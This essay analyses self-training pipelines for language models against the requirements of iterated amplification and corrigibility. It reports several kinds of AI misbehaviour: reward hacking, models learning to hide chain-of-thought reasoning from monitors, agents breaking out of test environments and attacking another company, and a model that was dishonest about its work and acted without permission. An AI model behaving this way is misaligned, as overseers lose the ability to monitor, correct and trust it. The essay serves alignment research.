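Here Δ(y) is the rise in the log-probability of draft y since the round began, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which was 0.1 in the Meta experiments, sets how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. Before training, both changes are zero, so σ(0) = 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after training the log-probability of B has risen by 3 and the log-probability of C has fallen by 7. The bracket is then 10, so σ(0.1 × 10) = 0.73 and the loss has fallen to 0.31. The new model is about 20 times more likely to write B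 word for word and about 1,100 times less likely to write C.

Nobody will ask for exactly that letter again, so the important effect of the change is on similar letters. B differs from C in tone, length and having a plan, and the pair doesn't show which difference led to the score. If warm, long letters with unchecked plans score higher than curt ones across thousands of pairs, the model learns all three traits together.

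Suppose the new model's four drafts in the next round are all warm and long, and it gives them average scores between 4.33 and 4.67. The best and worst then differ by one point in one of three gradings, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

The team reports three iterations. The first, M1, was ordinary fine-tuning on the human data. The next two trained on answers the model had judged itself. M2 started from M1's weights and used 3,964 pairs of answers, and M3 started from M2's weights and used 6,942. With GPT-4 as referee, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% for M1 to 15.38% for M2 and 20.44% for M3. The models' agreement with human rankings also rose, from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%, although no new grading examples had been added. The researchers also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and ranked the models in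 the same order. Mathematics and logical reasoning hardly improved, and the team took this as a sign that the method mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

The average length of an answer also rose, from 1,092 to 1,552 and then to 2,552, and the team knew that judges tend to rate longer answers more highly. Agreement with human judgments depended heavily on the wording of the grading prompt. With a different five-point prompt, the model trained without grading examples agreed with people on 26.6% of pairs, down from 65.1%. The person who writes the prompt therefore has considerable influence over what the loop selects for, even though no person sees the individual answers.

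The loop also relied on other models. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat, wrote the new requests, and Claude 2 compared checkpoints to decide when to stop each round's training. The team listed safety evaluation and longer runs as future work.

Later variants mostly try to repair the judge or the training signal. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) states the hope behind the design that each round improves both the answers and the grading, so that a better judge prepares better data. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the judge can instead stagnate, which limits the quality of the feedback and leads to reward hacking, where the model gets high scores without doing good work. Meta-Rewarding tries to address this by having the same model that answers and grades also grade its own gradings, and by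 training on the results. It also corrects for the preference for longer answers.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the shrinking gap in the illustration above. Over the rounds, the model's internal representations of the winning and losing answers become more similar. The DPO update depends on the difference between them, so it shrinks towards zero and training stalls. The paper proposes taking the losing answers from the initial model, whose outputs stay the same as the current model changes, and training a temporary "future" model to help supply better winning answers. This restores the training signal, but it also means that every round pushes the model away from the initial version, which is questionable if that is the version whose behaviour people checked.

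*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) also removes the grading prompt in its theoretical analysis. The reward for an answer is the log-probability that the current model gives it, and training enlarges the differences between answers in proportion to the gaps in that reward. Training therefore favors the answers that the model was already more likely to give.

### Answers a program can check

When a program can check a model's answers, reinforcement learning can use the results directly. One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares a model's attempts at the same problem with one another. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to write code that calculates rent arrears, and two pass the tests. Passing attempts score 1 and failing ones score 0, so the average is 0.25. The passing attempts are 0.75 above the average and the failing ones are 0.25 below it. After some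 rescaling, the update makes each attempt more or less likely according to how far it is above or below the average. The model then tries a new batch of problems.

Every update is therefore a small round of amplification and distillation, and the next update starts from the resulting weights. Microsoft (2026) built the training system for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 so that the model could improve steadily over many thousands of updates. It did one long training run on science and mathematics and another on code, and tracked progress on competition problems and real software repairs.

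A program that checks a model's work is hard to fool, but it gives little information about a long attempt because the whole chain of reasoning gets a single verdict at the end. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, compares this method with alternatives such as using a learned model to grade each intermediate step, which gives more frequent feedback. But the grader is an approximation, so the model in training can learn patterns of steps that score well without being good reasoning.

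Once reinforcement learning has produced a strong reasoning model, a developer can collect the reasoning it writes and fine-tune other models on it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its models' weights, did this in 2025, fine-tuning several smaller models on reasoning from its R1 model. If the developer instead fine-tunes the original base model on this reasoning, the process is much like STaR, except that a stronger model wrote the reasoning.

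DeepSeek's newer pipeline uses distillation to merge several models into one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agentic work, and instruction following. Each expert goes through supervised fine-tuning on data from its domain, then reinforcement learning with GRPO, guided by reward models designed around that domain's criteria for success. Reward models are learned, so the grader is not always a program.

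A single model then learns from all the experts through on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answer, and training compares its probabilities for each next word with the expert's. The experts are specialised versions of DeepSeek's own base model, so they are related to the student. The procedure first trains the experts and then combines them into one model, but it involves more than one round of training on the model's own outputs because the reinforcement learning in the first stage is itself a long loop.

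Microsoft decided against this kind of distillation for MAI-Thinking-1. Its first design principle is that a model should learn its capabilities instead of inheriting them. Microsoft argues that distillation is faster but produces intelligence that is harder to steer. This is an engineering argument, but it also bears on values, since a student that copies another model's reasoning word by word may also copy whatever else is in that reasoning, including values.

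A company can also continue training a model that another company developed. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) presents a coding model built from Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning for coding. Further training raised its score from 44.2% to 50.0% on one of Cognition's own coding benchmarks, and from 21.5% to 27.3% on the harder of two tests of work in a computer terminal. A developer like this may know exactly how many rounds of training it ran itself but much less about the earlier ones, so the number it reports would be a minimum.

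### A teacher made from the same model and a hint

STaR showed the model the correct answer as a hint and then hid it, and later work has developed this idea into a separate method. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a question, an expert's example response, and a prompt to answer in its own way. The student receives only the question. Training moves the student towards the answers it would have given if it had seen the example.

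The student writes the answers that the training uses, so the teacher can correct the mistakes the student actually makes. Write P(y|x) for the probability that the student gives answer y to question x, and Q(y|x, c) for the probability that the teacher gives it after also reading the demonstration c. The loss is

L = average over the student's own answers y of log [ P(y|x) / Q(y|x, c) ]

This is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the student's probability distribution differs from the teacher's and is zero when they match. It penalises the student for writing things the teacher would be unlikely to write. The forward divergence averages over what the teacher would write instead, so it penalises the student for giving little probability to anything the teacher favours. Shenfeld and colleagues derive their method from the reverse version but found that the forward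 version worked best in practice.

The reverse version can also be read as a reward for each word, equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. In an invented example from the housing letter, the student would write "overtime" with probability 0.30, but a teacher that has just read a letter by an officer who checked the tenant's hours gives that word 0.03. The reward for "overtime" is log(0.1), or about −2.3. If the student gives "if you are able" a probability of 0.05 and the teacher gives it 0.20, the reward is log(4), or about 1.4.

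No separate grader decides which answers to keep. *What Broke & Why* recommends word-by-word comparison with a strong teacher partly because there is no scorer to fool, but adds that the reward is only as valid as the teacher. Removing the scorer is an advantage when the teacher is an outside model of known quality. Here, though, the teacher is the student with a page of text added to its input, so training can go wrong whenever the model misreads the example. Shenfeld and colleagues build the teacher's weights from a running average of the student's, so the teacher also changes, slightly behind the student.

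Their experiments give some evidence that the hint works. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5 solved 42% of problems alone and all of them with a demonstration. The perfect score is unsurprising, because each demonstration answered the same question. The researchers also read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and found valid reasoning in all of them, with no mere copying, which is stronger evidence. The teacher diverged less from the original model (0.68) than a model given supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations did (1.26). When the researchers trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn, it kept each skill while learning the next. With supervised fine-tuning, performance on each task fell once training on the next one began.

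These tests measure skills, but the method can also be used to train other behaviour. Earlier work on context distillation trained a model to act as though a fixed prompt, such as a set of behavioural guidelines, were always present. Bai and colleagues had built earlier assistants on a context-distilled model, but dropped that step when they found that reinforcement learning improved the assistants much more. A developer could also put a set of values in the teacher's prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test how repeated distillation of that kind affects a model's safety.

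### A company that calls its training IDA

Deep Cogito, an AI company in San Francisco, calls its training method iterated distillation and amplification, which is Christiano's term. *Cogito v1 Preview* (April 2025) announced five open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters trained with this method. The company built them from Llama and Qwen base models in about 75 days.

The company describes the same two alternating steps, with amplification done by "subroutines that usually involve more computation". In a footnote, it compares these subroutines to step-by-step reasoning, checking answers, and sampling several responses. No human appears in either step. The company applies the procedure in every domain, including those where no program can check an answer and something else has to decide what counts as better.

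Deep Cogito presents this as an alignment strategy and justifies it by pointing to a limit on capability. It argues that smaller models are limited by the abilities of the larger models they learn from, and the largest models by the abilities of the people who prepare their data. The company wants a training signal that isn't limited by the overseer's intelligence. Christiano also wanted to get past this limit, but by making the overseer more capable along with the model.

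In July 2025 Deep Cogito extended the method to models of up to 671 billion parameters. Its *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) compares the method to AlphaGo, with the model's reasoning in place of tree search. For three of the four models, training mainly aimed to improve the answers they give without reasoning first. The largest received a training signal on its reasoning as well as on its final answer, but the company does not identify the source of the reasoning signal. It reports that this model's chains of reasoning were 60% shorter than those of DeepSeek's R1 at similar performance. The company put the cost of all eight models at less than $3.5 million, including the production of synthetic and human data, so people contributed some of the training data even though they don't appear in the two steps.

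The company has not said how many rounds it used for any of these models. Weights do not always seem to carry over from one release to the next. Deep Cogito's *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (November 2025) explains that post-training for v2.1 started again from DeepSeek's late-2024 base model, as it had for v2. Within a single release, the weights may or may not carry over between rounds.

Outsiders cannot settle the question by inspecting the code, because the repository that the European Open Source AI Index (2026) lists for v2.1 contains no training code. The index, which catalogues how open such models are, also found no peer-reviewed paper. Deep Cogito's evidence is benchmark scores, which the company cautions correlate only loosely with usefulness. None of its three announcements reports testing whether the models' values changed during training, which readers would most want to know about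 a method with this name.

### What closed laboratories keep to themselves

Deep Cogito at least releases its models' weights, so anyone can test them. Laboratories that sell access to their models without releasing the weights usually disclose less about training. OpenAI withheld the training method and details of how it built the dataset from its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. The documents that laboratories publish with new models tend to focus on evaluations and risks and describe post-training in general terms.

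To judge a self-training loop, an outsider would need details that are missing: the number of rounds, how much of the data a model had written, which model graded each round, and whether that grader was an ancestor of the model in training. It would also help to know whether each round restarted from a fixed model and how often a person overruled the grader. Anthropic published comparable details for Constitutional AI in 2022, including the number of comparisons of each kind. Bai and colleagues argued at the time that even public human labels reveal little about a model's training goals, because nobody can take in tens of thousands of them, whereas anyone can read a short list of principles. Such a list is less informative when nobody outside the laboratory knows which model applied it or how many times.

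## Which requirements do these pipelines drop, and what stands in their place?

The published recipes are detailed enough to compare the five designs with the seven requirements of iterated amplification. In the table, "kept" means that a recipe meets the requirement, "weakened" that it meets it only in part, and "dropped" that it does not meet it at all. "Undisclosed" means that the developers who use the design have published too little to tell. The verdicts apply to the recipes as written, and several are close calls.

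| Requirement | Keeping correct answers | Constitutional AI | Self-rewarding | Verifiable rewards | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aligned start | Dropped | Weakened | Kept | Undisclosed | Weakened |
| 2. Human-directed amplification | Dropped | Weakened | Dropped | Dropped | Weakened |
| 3. No misaligned optimisation | Weakened | Weakened | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |
| 4. Narrow distillation | Kept | Weakened | Weakened | Dropped | Kept |
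| 5. No external reward | Dropped | Weakened | Weakened | Dropped | Kept |
| 6. Overseer more capable than learner | Weakened | Weakened | Dropped | Dropped | Weakened |
| 7. Measures against rare failures | Dropped | Weakened | Dropped | Undisclosed | Dropped |

None of the designs keeps human direction, a stronger overseer or measures against rare failures. All three require a person, or something more capable than the learner, to examine the model's work during training. Some designs do keep requirements about how training starts and what form it takes, but a recipe can meet those without that oversight.

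### The starting model and the person in charge

Cotra's A[0] starts by imitating a person on work she can do herself. Self-rewarding training comes closest to this, because M1 learned to answer requests from 3,200 good answers that people wrote. The team left safety evaluation for later, so "kept" describes only how M1 learned, not what it learned.

Constitutional AI starts from an assistant that often complies with harmful requests. That assistant may be well aligned with its user in Christiano's narrow sense. The company training it wants something else, so the procedure is designed to move it towards the company's principles. Iterated amplification has no such step because its steps only have to preserve existing alignment.

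The remaining designs start from whatever model the developer has. STaR returns in every round to a pretrained model that hasn't been trained to do what anyone wants. Shenfeld and colleagues started from Qwen 2.5, another developer's model, and didn't test how their method affected its safety. DeepSeek gave its experts supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and Cognition started from a model that another company had already trained at length. In neither case does the earlier training establish whether the model that entered the loop was trying to do what its new developer wanted.

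The first requirement these pipelines dropped was the human who directs amplification. By 2022, STaR worked without anyone deciding which line of reasoning to pursue or which intermediate result to believe. Self-rewarding training and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards also have no human in this role.

In Constitutional AI, human instructions do guide the rewriting step, through the written principles. Bai and colleagues also gave the model worked examples of critiques and revisions, because it sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision. But the pipeline picks the principle for each rewrite at random, whereas a person would choose one that fits the request.

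Self-distillation has no grader, but the teacher reads an expert's answer to each question, and if a person wrote that answer, her judgement influences every example. However, she writes it before the model responds and doesn't see how the model uses it. She can show an instalment plan that doesn't rely on overtime, but she can't reject a plan that does, as the housing officer could.

Iterated amplification allowed a model to stand in for the human, as H′ did in the 2018 experiment, as long as the model kept learning from the human's new decisions. None of the five designs meets even this looser requirement, because none collects new human decisions as the model changes.

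### Search, imitation and scores

Self-distillation meets the ban on misaligned optimisation fairly easily, since it never generates a set of candidates and selects among them. STaR does select, but it does so by checking answers against an answer key, so a persuasive wrong answer has no advantage over a clumsy one. Bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer still passes. Reinforced Self-Training replaces the key with a scoring model, which can be wrong.

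In Constitutional AI, the critique and revision stage does not select among competing answers. The later stage searches for answers that the preference model scores highly. Overtraining in that stage produced stock phrases of comfort, a small, documented case of what the requirement was meant to prevent. Self-rewarding training selects the best of four answers by the model's own judgment and then trains on the result. Average answer length more than doubled between M1 and M3, although longer answers were not a criterion in the rubric.

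Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards is a long search for high scores. That is harmless if a high score and a good answer are the same thing, as they are for an arithmetic problem. But when an agent works for hours on a computer, a test usually covers only part of what its users care about, and an agent that exploits a gap in the test gets the same reward as one that did the work.

The distillation methods differ in the same way. STaR imitates answers that reached a known result, and self-distillation compares the student with its teacher word by word, so both stay near the narrow end of Cotra's scale. Constitutional AI and self-rewarding training judge one answer at a time, which at least keeps the horizon short. The reward for a long agentic attempt arrives at the end and depends on the outcome, as at the broad end of the scale. Christiano was willing to use reinforcement learning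 for distillation, but he wanted someone who understood each action to approve it, which a test at the end of the attempt can't do.

Verifiable rewards break the ban on external reward. This is probably the least worrying breach in the table, because Christiano and colleagues were mainly concerned with tasks that no program can check exactly. But large training runs mix such tasks with checkable ones. DeepSeek used learned reward models alongside its reinforcement learning. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the graders in some of OpenAI's training as language models that read transcripts and produce scores, which feed into the reward. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

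Self-rewarding training technically meets the ban on external scores because it uses none. Removing the external score helps only if something better replaces it. The objective was supposed to come from a person's way of combining answers, but here it comes from the model's reading of a five-point rubric.

### Judges and inspections

When a model grades its own work, the judge is only slightly more capable than the learner, because they are the same model. The judge has a small advantage because reading a finished letter is easier than writing one, and averaging three gradings removes some noise. After the last round, it still disagreed with human rankings on nearly one pair in five. It also has no advantage in spotting what the writer doesn't know. If the model overlooks the tenant's illness when it drafts the letter, it may well overlook it again when it grades the draft.

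Bai and colleagues made their feedback model somewhat stronger than a single reading by having it reason step by step and averaging its judgements over five samples of reasoning, though the averaging added only a small further gain. This amplified the judge slightly, but they did not amplify it further as the assistant improved. In self-distillation, the demonstration makes the teacher much stronger than the student on the current question, but the two are about equal on everything else. A unit test is extremely reliable for one property of a program but provides no information about the rest, including whether the model wrote the program in order to pass the test.

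Constitutional AI does best on rare failures. Its training set consisted largely of prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour, and the human-written ones came from conversations in which crowdworkers tried to bait a model. Hubinger, however, wanted prompts like these every time the teacher changed, along with inspection of the network's internals. The published recipes for STaR, self-rewarding training and self-distillation include nothing comparable. Large laboratories do inspect the models they train by reinforcement learning, but they are rated "undisclosed" here because they have published more about their procedures than about the results for particular runs.

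### Where people still take part

Bai and colleagues wrote that in the longer term they wanted to make human supervision as effective as possible, rather than remove it, and they thought a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop the principles. Crowdworkers made more than 18,000 comparisons across 24 saved versions of the models. People therefore worked at the start of the process, writing principles and collecting prompts, and at the end, comparing saved models. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that this arrangement automates decisions and "quite possibly" obscures them.

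Anthropic now has a much broader constitution for its Claude models and intends to check a representative sample of the post-training data and rewards that bear on its released models for egregious inconsistencies with it. The company plans to describe this process in its published risk reports. It also reserves the right to use further guidelines and data, such as human preference labels, without publishing them, provided they are in line with the constitution. The checks would cover the company's main models first and later extend to others in high-stakes use, including models that it uses only internally.

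This goes further than checking the finished model. But Anthropic undertakes to look for inconsistencies that "Claude itself can detect", which brings back the problem of the overseer. Claude can read far more training data than any team of people, and it is probably a good judge of obvious conflicts with a written document. Anything it misses because of its own training would stay in the data.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and attacked another company. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a term from aviation and nuclear power for a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks. OpenAI calls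 this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI models are hard to treat as rigorously as aircraft.

Most of the technical measures concern the people and systems that check training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI recommends having both people and AI agents review training datasets. It also recommends that developers adjust graders to penalise models that exploit a test environment, and track whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what a monitor needs to read. A live monitor should watch for misaligned actions and alert a person, and the run should pause automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training, not deployment inside or outside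 the company.

People at OpenAI also have to approve the run. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, a colleague who did not write the safety case must write a dissent, looking for flaws in the case and estimating the risk independently, and the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Iterated amplification has no equivalent step. Christiano's human decides thousands of small questions inside the process, but not whether the process may continue.

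By November 2026, OpenAI was reporting that it had introduced safety cases. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI writes that alignment is less certain during training, so it relies more on containment and monitoring then, and keeps models in sandboxes and virtual machines, away from the live internet.

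The proposal and current practice differ most sharply on whether intermediate models must be aligned. Iterated amplification requires every one to be, because each helps train the next. OpenAI assumes that an intermediate model may be misaligned and contains it. This containment protects other people's computers during training, but it does not affect what the model learns or the examples it might write for a successor.

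The company has also used its power to stop a release, scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship, in September 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. People found the decline by examining the trained model, but Jain doesn't identify in the interview what in the training caused it.

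OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. If a run goes wrong and the lab restarts from the earlier weights, the bad tendencies are discarded along with the newer weights, but they could survive in anything the discarded model wrote or graded for other models. The September guidelines address this. *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that OpenAI wants developers to be able to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model so that they can remove the effects of its outputs. The outlet gives its own examples of such uses, generating data and grading. A record of these uses would be valuable in any self-training loop, and iterated amplification never listed it as a requirement. It becomes useful once someone has discovered that the model was misaligned.

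### A loop with almost no human design

Human designers contribute to all five recipes, so it's hard to tell how much their contribution matters. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) removed nearly all of it in an experiment reported in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*. They wanted to know why some researchers report that models improve by training on their own text while others report that models get worse. The successes tended to come from strong models with carefully designed prompts and filters, and the failures from tiny models that generated text freely. So they tested reasonably strong models with a crude procedure.

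The researchers used the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open model whose original training text is public. In each round the model wrote one billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then trained on them as if they were ordinary text. The new model then wrote the next billion. In one version the model started from an empty prompt, and in others from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a passage in the original training data. After each of three rounds, the researchers measured the average score on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They also measured perplexity on the original training text, which is lower when a model predicts that text better. GPT-4o compared samples of the generated and original text and chose the better training material. The results for the empty prompt were as follows.

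| Model | Round | Average test score | Perplexity | Generated text judged better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Start | 59.9 | 11.04 | |
| 7B | 1 | 59.5 | 11.34 | 10.8% |
| 7B | 2 | 58.9 | 11.65 | 6.2% |
| 7B | 3 | 58.6 | 11.84 | 1.4% |
| 13B | Start | 65.3 | 9.61 | |
| 13B | 1 | 64.5 | 9.32 | 18.0% |
| 13B | 2 | 64.2 | 9.96 | 11.7% |
| 13B | 3 | 63.6 | 10.24 | 7.4% |

Both models' average scores fell in every round. Perplexity rose in every round except the larger model's first. The versions with longer prompts also ended with lower scores and higher perplexity than at the start. These losses are modest, and a user might not notice a drop of 1.3 points. The text itself deteriorated much more visibly, and GPT-4o preferred the 7B model's writing in only about one comparison in seventy.

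Nakamura and colleagues then tried to explain the decline. They had the 7B model generate three times as much text and kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity, as measured by the same model. None of these filters raised the average score above the starting point. A lack of variety in the text didn't explain the losses either. Training on a billion tokens of real, curated text with the same settings raised the 7B model's average to 60.6 and left the 13B model's unchanged, so the learning rate and other settings probably didn't cause the decline. The remaining explanation was the quality of the generated text.

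They conclude that decline is inherent in naive self-training, and that successful self-improvement probably comes from "human-designed, strategic synthetic pipelines that inject external intelligence". Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because they didn't test any well-designed pipeline and inferred the role of human designers from other people's successes. One of those successes, Huang and colleagues' majority vote, used no correct answers from outside. People chose the questions and thought of taking a vote. If that counts as external intelligence, a small amount seems to have been enough for a gain of almost eight points in mathematics.

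The procedure also continued pre-training, without instructions or preferences, and the tests measured skill. Higher test scores do not show whether a self-training loop also keeps the model's values stable, and designers usually choose their filters with the scores in mind.

### Is it enough to design the loop?

The table can be read as showing that humans have moved from making each decision to designing the system that makes them. There are good arguments for this change. Cotra worried about how much of H's attention the method would need, and a tired person approving her four-hundredth subanswer of the day may be no better a safeguard than a well-tested grading prompt. Design decisions are also few enough to debate in public, and when a designer corrects a principle, the correction applies to every example in the next run. Iterated amplification was also meant to reduce human labour,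 by training H′ to imitate the human's decisions. On this reading, current pipelines have gone further in the same direction, and the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that people can still catch a bad result at the end.

The objection is that people who see only the design and the finished model can't catch errors that enter between them. Redwood Research reviewed one such error. In some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models, graders accidentally saw the chain of thought, against OpenAI's own rule. This could happen without a bad design decision. OpenAI found the error, published an analysis and presented evidence that the models' reasoning had remained useful for monitoring, and Redwood mostly agreed. The case also shows that a laboratory can trace such an error afterwards, at least when it concerns which text went to which program and the logs record it.

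Errors of judgement are harder to detect. Quintin Pope, who worked on the problem with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, describes a model that improves its own training data by removing texts it considers factually implausible. If the model is slightly biased against some group of people, it will find favourable texts about them a little less plausible than hostile ones and remove more of them. The next model will then learn from more hostile data and apply the same instruction with a stronger bias. Pope presents this as an argument and reports no experiment. Someone reviewing the process would find a sensible instruction and mostly correct deletions.

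Sampling the data, as Anthropic plans to do, should help with some errors more than others. Suppose that one training example in a thousand contains a flagrant fault, such as an invented phone call in a letter to a tenant. A reviewer who reads 500 random examples has a chance of

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

of coming across at least one, and she needs about 3,000 to bring the chance to 95%. That is feasible for a person and trivial for a model. But if every letter in the set is slightly too eager to please, no letter is faulty on its own, and reading more of them doesn't help unless she compares the whole set with what she would have wanted. Some traits may even pass through data in which no reviewer can see anything wrong.

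The first reading is more persuasive for some tasks than for others. When a program can check the answer exactly, the designer has settled in advance what counts as good, and a person in the middle has little to add. In the housing officer's letter, the decision to keep a sentence about the consequences of debt depended on the particular tenant and debt. A rubric could include "be clear about consequences" and "don't frighten the reader", but someone still has to decide how to balance them, and in self-training the model decides. The second reading therefore seems stronger for tasks of this kind. The laboratories' own plans support this, since dataset reviews, live monitors and records of downstream use would be unnecessary if a good design and a final test were enough.

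*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI also agreed to give four outside organisations access to some of the resources its researchers use, including training data, source code and versions of models saved during training. One of the four, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside the company for four months. The claims it will assess include that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and that any reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI may also request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

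## Why did its proponents expect alignment to survive repetition?

Each of the seven requirements applies to a single round. Christiano's reason for expecting many rounds to end well was an argument by induction, which shows that something is true at the start and that each step passes it on:

1. A[0] is aligned.
2. If A[n] is aligned, then amplifying and distilling it produces an aligned A[n+1].
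3. Therefore every model in the sequence is aligned, however capable it becomes.

If iterated amplification works, nobody ever has to control a system far beyond their own ability. In a 2017 exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who doubted the proposal, Paul Christiano pointed out that people can build an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 before they try to build one with an IQ of 200.

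The second premise has to hold without exception. A LessWrong commenter supposed that each step preserves alignment with a probability of 99.9%. The chance that alignment survives n steps is then 0.999^n, which is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. Changing the size of the steps doesn't remove the problem. Smaller steps keep the overseer closer to the learner but require more of them, and each one adds a risk.

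Values can also shift by degrees. Let e(n) be the distance between what the model values after n rounds and what its overseer wanted. Suppose each round adds a small error d and also removes a fraction r of the error already there:

e(n+1) = (1 − r) × e(n) + d

If r is zero and the errors all point the same way, the distance after n rounds is n × d, which grows without limit. If r is 0.2, a model that starts with no error never gets further away than 5d. The inductive argument therefore needs either steps that preserve alignment perfectly, which no known training method offers, or something that repairs small errors. Researchers who build formal models of repeated training look for that repair in the statistics of the data, while Christiano looked for it in the model's motives and in redundancy.

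### A model that helps people correct it

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano called an agent corrigible if it helps its overseers find out whether they built the right AI, fix their mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control. Earlier discussions had mostly concerned narrower behaviour, such as not interfering with an off-switch.

An agent will generally prefer to build agents that share its preferences. If it has inherited a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, it will pass the distortion on, and its successors may add to it. But a corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It can do so without knowing exactly what those preferences are, because it knows the overseer would like its approximation of them to improve.

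Suppose the housing officer's model has become slightly too eager to please after three rounds, and she asks why its letters keep offering tenants terms that the association can't honour. A corrigible model looks for the cause, reports it honestly and helps her write training examples to remove it. The eagerness doesn't have to fade by itself, as long as it isn't strong enough to make the model hide the problem from her.

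Christiano described this as a "basin of attraction", the set of starting points from which a process ends up in the same place. On his account, developers can copy human values imperfectly, as long as they get close enough that the model helps with the rest. He compared the usual picture of AI design to walking along a balance beam, where any slip means a fall, and his own picture to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes lead a walker back.

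Christiano thought corrigibility would be fairly easy to learn and keep, for two reasons. First, the agent he had in mind acts on the overseer's short-term preferences, including her preferences about the agent itself. It turns off when she presses the button because she wants it to, and predicting this takes little knowledge of her. Second, he thought predicting whether a person would object to a deception is easier than devising the deception, so more capable models should find corrigibility easier. He excluded agents that are corrigible only because it serves long-term values they share with the overseer, since a slight difference in those values gives the agent a reason to resist correction.

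The same reasoning applies to amplification. A group of copies may have somewhat different values from any single copy, but the group will keep trying to correct the difference unless it is large enough to destroy corrigibility. "Aligned" can then be a yes-or-no property in the induction, and developers can focus on preventing distinct failures instead of measuring every small change.

Christiano called his account "still not quite right and not at all formal". He conceded that some small changes to a mind would make it lose its alignment, and that learned corrigibility does not adequately protect against failures on unfamiliar inputs.

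The argument requires both a model and people who question it, but in a self-training loop nobody asks the model why its letters promise too much. A corrigible model might still help a little, because it could mark down drafts that it expects people to object to. But its idea of what people object to comes from earlier training, and nothing in the loop updates it. If the model wrongly believes that the association welcomes generous terms, it will write generous letters and give them high scores in good faith. Selection doesn't reward corrigibility either, because none of the five criteria in the self-rewarding rubric covers whether an answer keeps people informed or in control. Whether the trait survives therefore depends on how strong it was at the start.

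People who test the model between releases can provide the missing oversight, but they test it after thousands of updates, and by then it may have changed in ways they don't think to check.

### What a vote can repair

Corrigibility was meant to address gradual change. Christiano proposed a separate remedy, reliability amplification, for a model that usually works well but occasionally fails badly.

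Amplification makes such failures more common because it uses many calls. If each call fails 1% of the time, independently, and one bad subanswer can spoil the result, then ten calls produce a bad result with probability

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

If three independent copies answer each call and the majority answer is used, a call fails only when at least two copies fail. When each copy fails 1% of the time, this happens with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, so at least one of ten such calls fails about 0.3% of the time. But if all three copies share half of their failures, perhaps because they misread the same kind of sentence, the vote removes almost all of the other failures and none of the shared ones. The shared failures alone spoil 1 − 0.995^10, or about 4.9%, of the results.

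The difference grows with repetition. The following figures are based on a starting failure rate of 0.1%, ten calls per round, and distillation that copies the amplified system perfectly, including its failures.

| Round | One copy per call | Majority of three independent copies | Majority of three copies that share half their failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.003% | 0.5% |
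| 2 | 9.5% | Under 0.00001% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 63% | Effectively zero | 12% |

Repetition makes the system more reliable if its copies fail independently. When they share failures, those failures still multiply about fivefold per round with the vote, compared with about tenfold without it.

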